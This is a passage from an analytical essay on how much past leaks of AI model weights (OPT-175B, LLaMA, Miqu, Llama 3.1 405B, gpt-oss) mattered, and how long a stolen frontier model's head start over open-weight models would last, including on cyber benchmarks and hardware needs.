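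People built a modest amount on OPT-175B. Meta turned it into a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, and later into OPT-IML, a version that follows instructions. Outside researchers mostly used it to test ways of compressing very large models. GPTQ, the quantization method that helped make the leaked LLaMA weights useful and that hobbyists applied to hundreds of LLaMA derivatives, came partly from this work, although OPT-175B itself never leaked. GPTQ compressed the model to about 3 bits per weight, or 66 GB, which fits on one data-centre GPU.

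OPT-175B had few derivatives, but not necessarily because it didn't leak. LLaMA 13B mostly beat it at less than a tenth of the size, and even at 4 bits OPT-175B needs about 88 GB. Hobbyists who wanted an OPT model could also download a smaller one. Even so, in July 2023 only 252 model names on Hugging Face contained "opt", while LLaMA probably had more than 1,000 derivatives there. The OPT models that anyone could lawfully download therefore attracted less work than LLaMA, which suggests that quality mattered a great deal.

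A leak of OPT-175B also could have mattered only briefly, because in July 2022 an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a model of almost the same size and roughly similar quality, for anyone to download.

### Leaks just before a release

Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, was the largest model Meta had offered to the public. The licence reproduced in Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) gives the release date as 23 July 2024. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before the release.

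The reported file sizes make the leak fairly credible. GenAI360 gives almost 820 GB, and Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives about 764 "G", which is the same size if "G" means the larger, binary gigabyte. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights should take 810 GB, which is close to both.

The leak gave a head start of one day, and downloading the files would have used up much of it. At 100 megabits a second, 820 GB takes about 18 hours. Holding the model at full precision then required at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. Willison noted that the 8-bit version Meta published with the official release could run on a single server. There are no known derivatives from the day of the leak. The official files also came with a licence that, for the first time, let developers use a Llama model's output to improve other models.

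The gpt-oss leak probably gave outsiders nothing to run. In *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, Daws (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the evidence came from deleted repositories and configuration files. TAO Daily's article under the same headline describes screenshots of repositories named gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on accounts that featured OpenAI staff. A configuration file describes a model's design but doesn't contain its weights. One leaked file showed that the model had 128 "experts", parts of the network, only a few of which process each token.

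OpenAI released both models under a permissive licence four days later, on 5 August (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). Programmers could in principle have used those four days to prepare their software for the new design, but they couldn't fine-tune the models until the weights were released.

### What the cases have in common

| Model | Access before the leak | Weights | What leaked | Time to an authorised substitute | Known derivatives |
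|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Researchers Meta approved | 175 billion | Nothing known | – | A few, with approved access |
| LLaMA | Researchers Meta approved | 7 to 65 billion | All four base models at 16 bits | 63 to 137 days for most uses | Probably over 1,000 in five months |
| Miqu | An early customer of Mistral | 69 billion | Three quantized files of a finished chat model | 0 to 81 days for general use | More than 100 |
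| Llama 3.1 405B | Not yet released | 405 billion | Apparently the full 16-bit weights | 1 day | None known from that day |
| gpt-oss | Not yet released | 21 and 117 billion | Names and configuration files | 4 days | None |

Only the LLaMA and Miqu leaks gave people usable files and enough time to build on them, and both models had derivatives within days. LLaMA had many more, but it also had a longer head start, sizes that fit on home computers, and true base models at full precision, so the table can't show which of these advantages mattered most. The Llama 3.1 405B leak shows that leaking the complete weights of a very good model can add almost nothing if the developer is about to release them anyway.

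The counts also cover different periods. The most one can conclude from two informative cases is that the number of derivatives seems to depend on whether people can run the model and how long they would otherwise wait for one as good.

### The gap between open and closed models

If someone leaked a leading closed model today, its head start would last until an open-weight model matched it. The time open models have recently taken to catch up is a reasonable guide to how long that would be, though nobody can measure it in advance.

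*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reaches a given score and the release of an open model's weights with that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. If someone had leaked Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, its head start by this measure would have been at least 64 days. It could be slightly longer because a closed model that "matched or exceeded" an open one may still be a little better.

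By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without an open model better than Kimi. The gap grows between open releases and shrinks when a better open model comes out, so its value on any one day is only a rough guide. The effect of a leak also depends on its timing. If Fable 5.1 had leaked 30 days after its release, only about 34 days of the head start would have remained.

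For other open models, Raschka gives gaps at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind, which matters to users who won't run a Chinese model. Using its own index, Epoch AI found a similar gap, averaging four months between January and May 2026. That is 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

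A general-purpose closed model leaked soon after its release would therefore probably have a head start of two to four months, about as long as LLaMA's and somewhat longer than Miqu's. It could easily be longer. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked the same kind of gap over time and found that it ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

The answer also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes an index on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On that index, an open model had already overtaken Fable 5.1, whereas Raschka's index puts the two at about the same level.

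### Skills on which open models lag further

The head start would be longer for some uses. In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this:

| Model | Weights public? | Released (2026) | Cybersecurity score |
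|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | By September | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | No | By October | 171 |

Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so small differences aren't reliable.

Anthropic's account of the same model suggests a shorter wait. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, because the model could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points behind in October, but a model can be good enough to build a working attack without matching Mythos Preview on every test. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April only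 for that ability would have gained a head start of about five months.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The head start in cyber therefore seems to be shrinking.

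Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, but can't easily do so for a private one. The two sets of benchmarks may also measure different skills, which could explain part of the difference.

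Tests on practical tasks also suggest that a leaked model might stay useful for real work for longer than three months. Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, where the best closed models did well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months between open and closed models on a test that asks about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

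### Unreleased models and hardware

All these figures count from the day a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model 60 days before releasing it, and open models catch up 64 days after the release, someone who steals it the day it is finished has a head start of 124 days. The head start could be much longer if the stolen model is the company's best and the company never releases it.

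Hardware requirements, however, would limit how many people could run a leaked model today. The smallest LLaMA could run on a laptop, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 1,400 GB, which requires at least eighteen 80 GB GPUs. Companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret, but the best ones may well need comparable hardware.

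An organisation could afford eighteen GPUs, which would cost about $860 a day at the $2 an hour per GPU that Presser assumed in 2023. But a reputable cloud company would have good reason to refuse to host stolen weights, and a business that used them would risk being sued. As with LLaMA, the people most able to use the leak lawfully would gain nothing, and this time most hobbyists couldn't run the files either.

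People would also have less need for leaked weights today. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the best closed models within a year. A hobbyist with one gaming card would probably do better to wait for the next small open model than to download a very large leaked one, so a leak in 2026 would be unlikely to set off a burst of open development like that of spring 2023.

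### LLaMA and Miqu as precedents for theft

Commentators drew general lessons from the LLaMA leak almost at once. The Decoder ran a headline calling secure AI deployment "more of a pipe dream". In an online discussion that March, one participant argued that Meta's way of distributing LLaMA made a leak inevitable. Another replied that OPT-175B had also been available on request and hadn't leaked.

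The number of copies partly explains the difference. If each person with a copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 63% for 1,000 people and 2% for 20. Meta seems to have sent LLaMA to a great many people within days. A company that offers its model only online doesn't give users the files, so LLaMA's leak is weak evidence of how likely such a model is to leak. Miqu is a partial exception because an employee of just one customer leaked it, but Mistral had still given that customer a copy.

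This calculation also doesn't apply to deliberate theft. Someone who breaks into a company's computers chooses the target, and success depends on the company's security, which neither leak tested, rather than on how many trustworthy people have a copy.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are better evidence of what happens after the weights get out. Both models stayed in circulation, but the leakers had shared both publicly. A government or criminal group that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret. The group could then use the model for months while nobody else fine-tuned it, merged it or wrote software for it, and the theft would not speed up open development.
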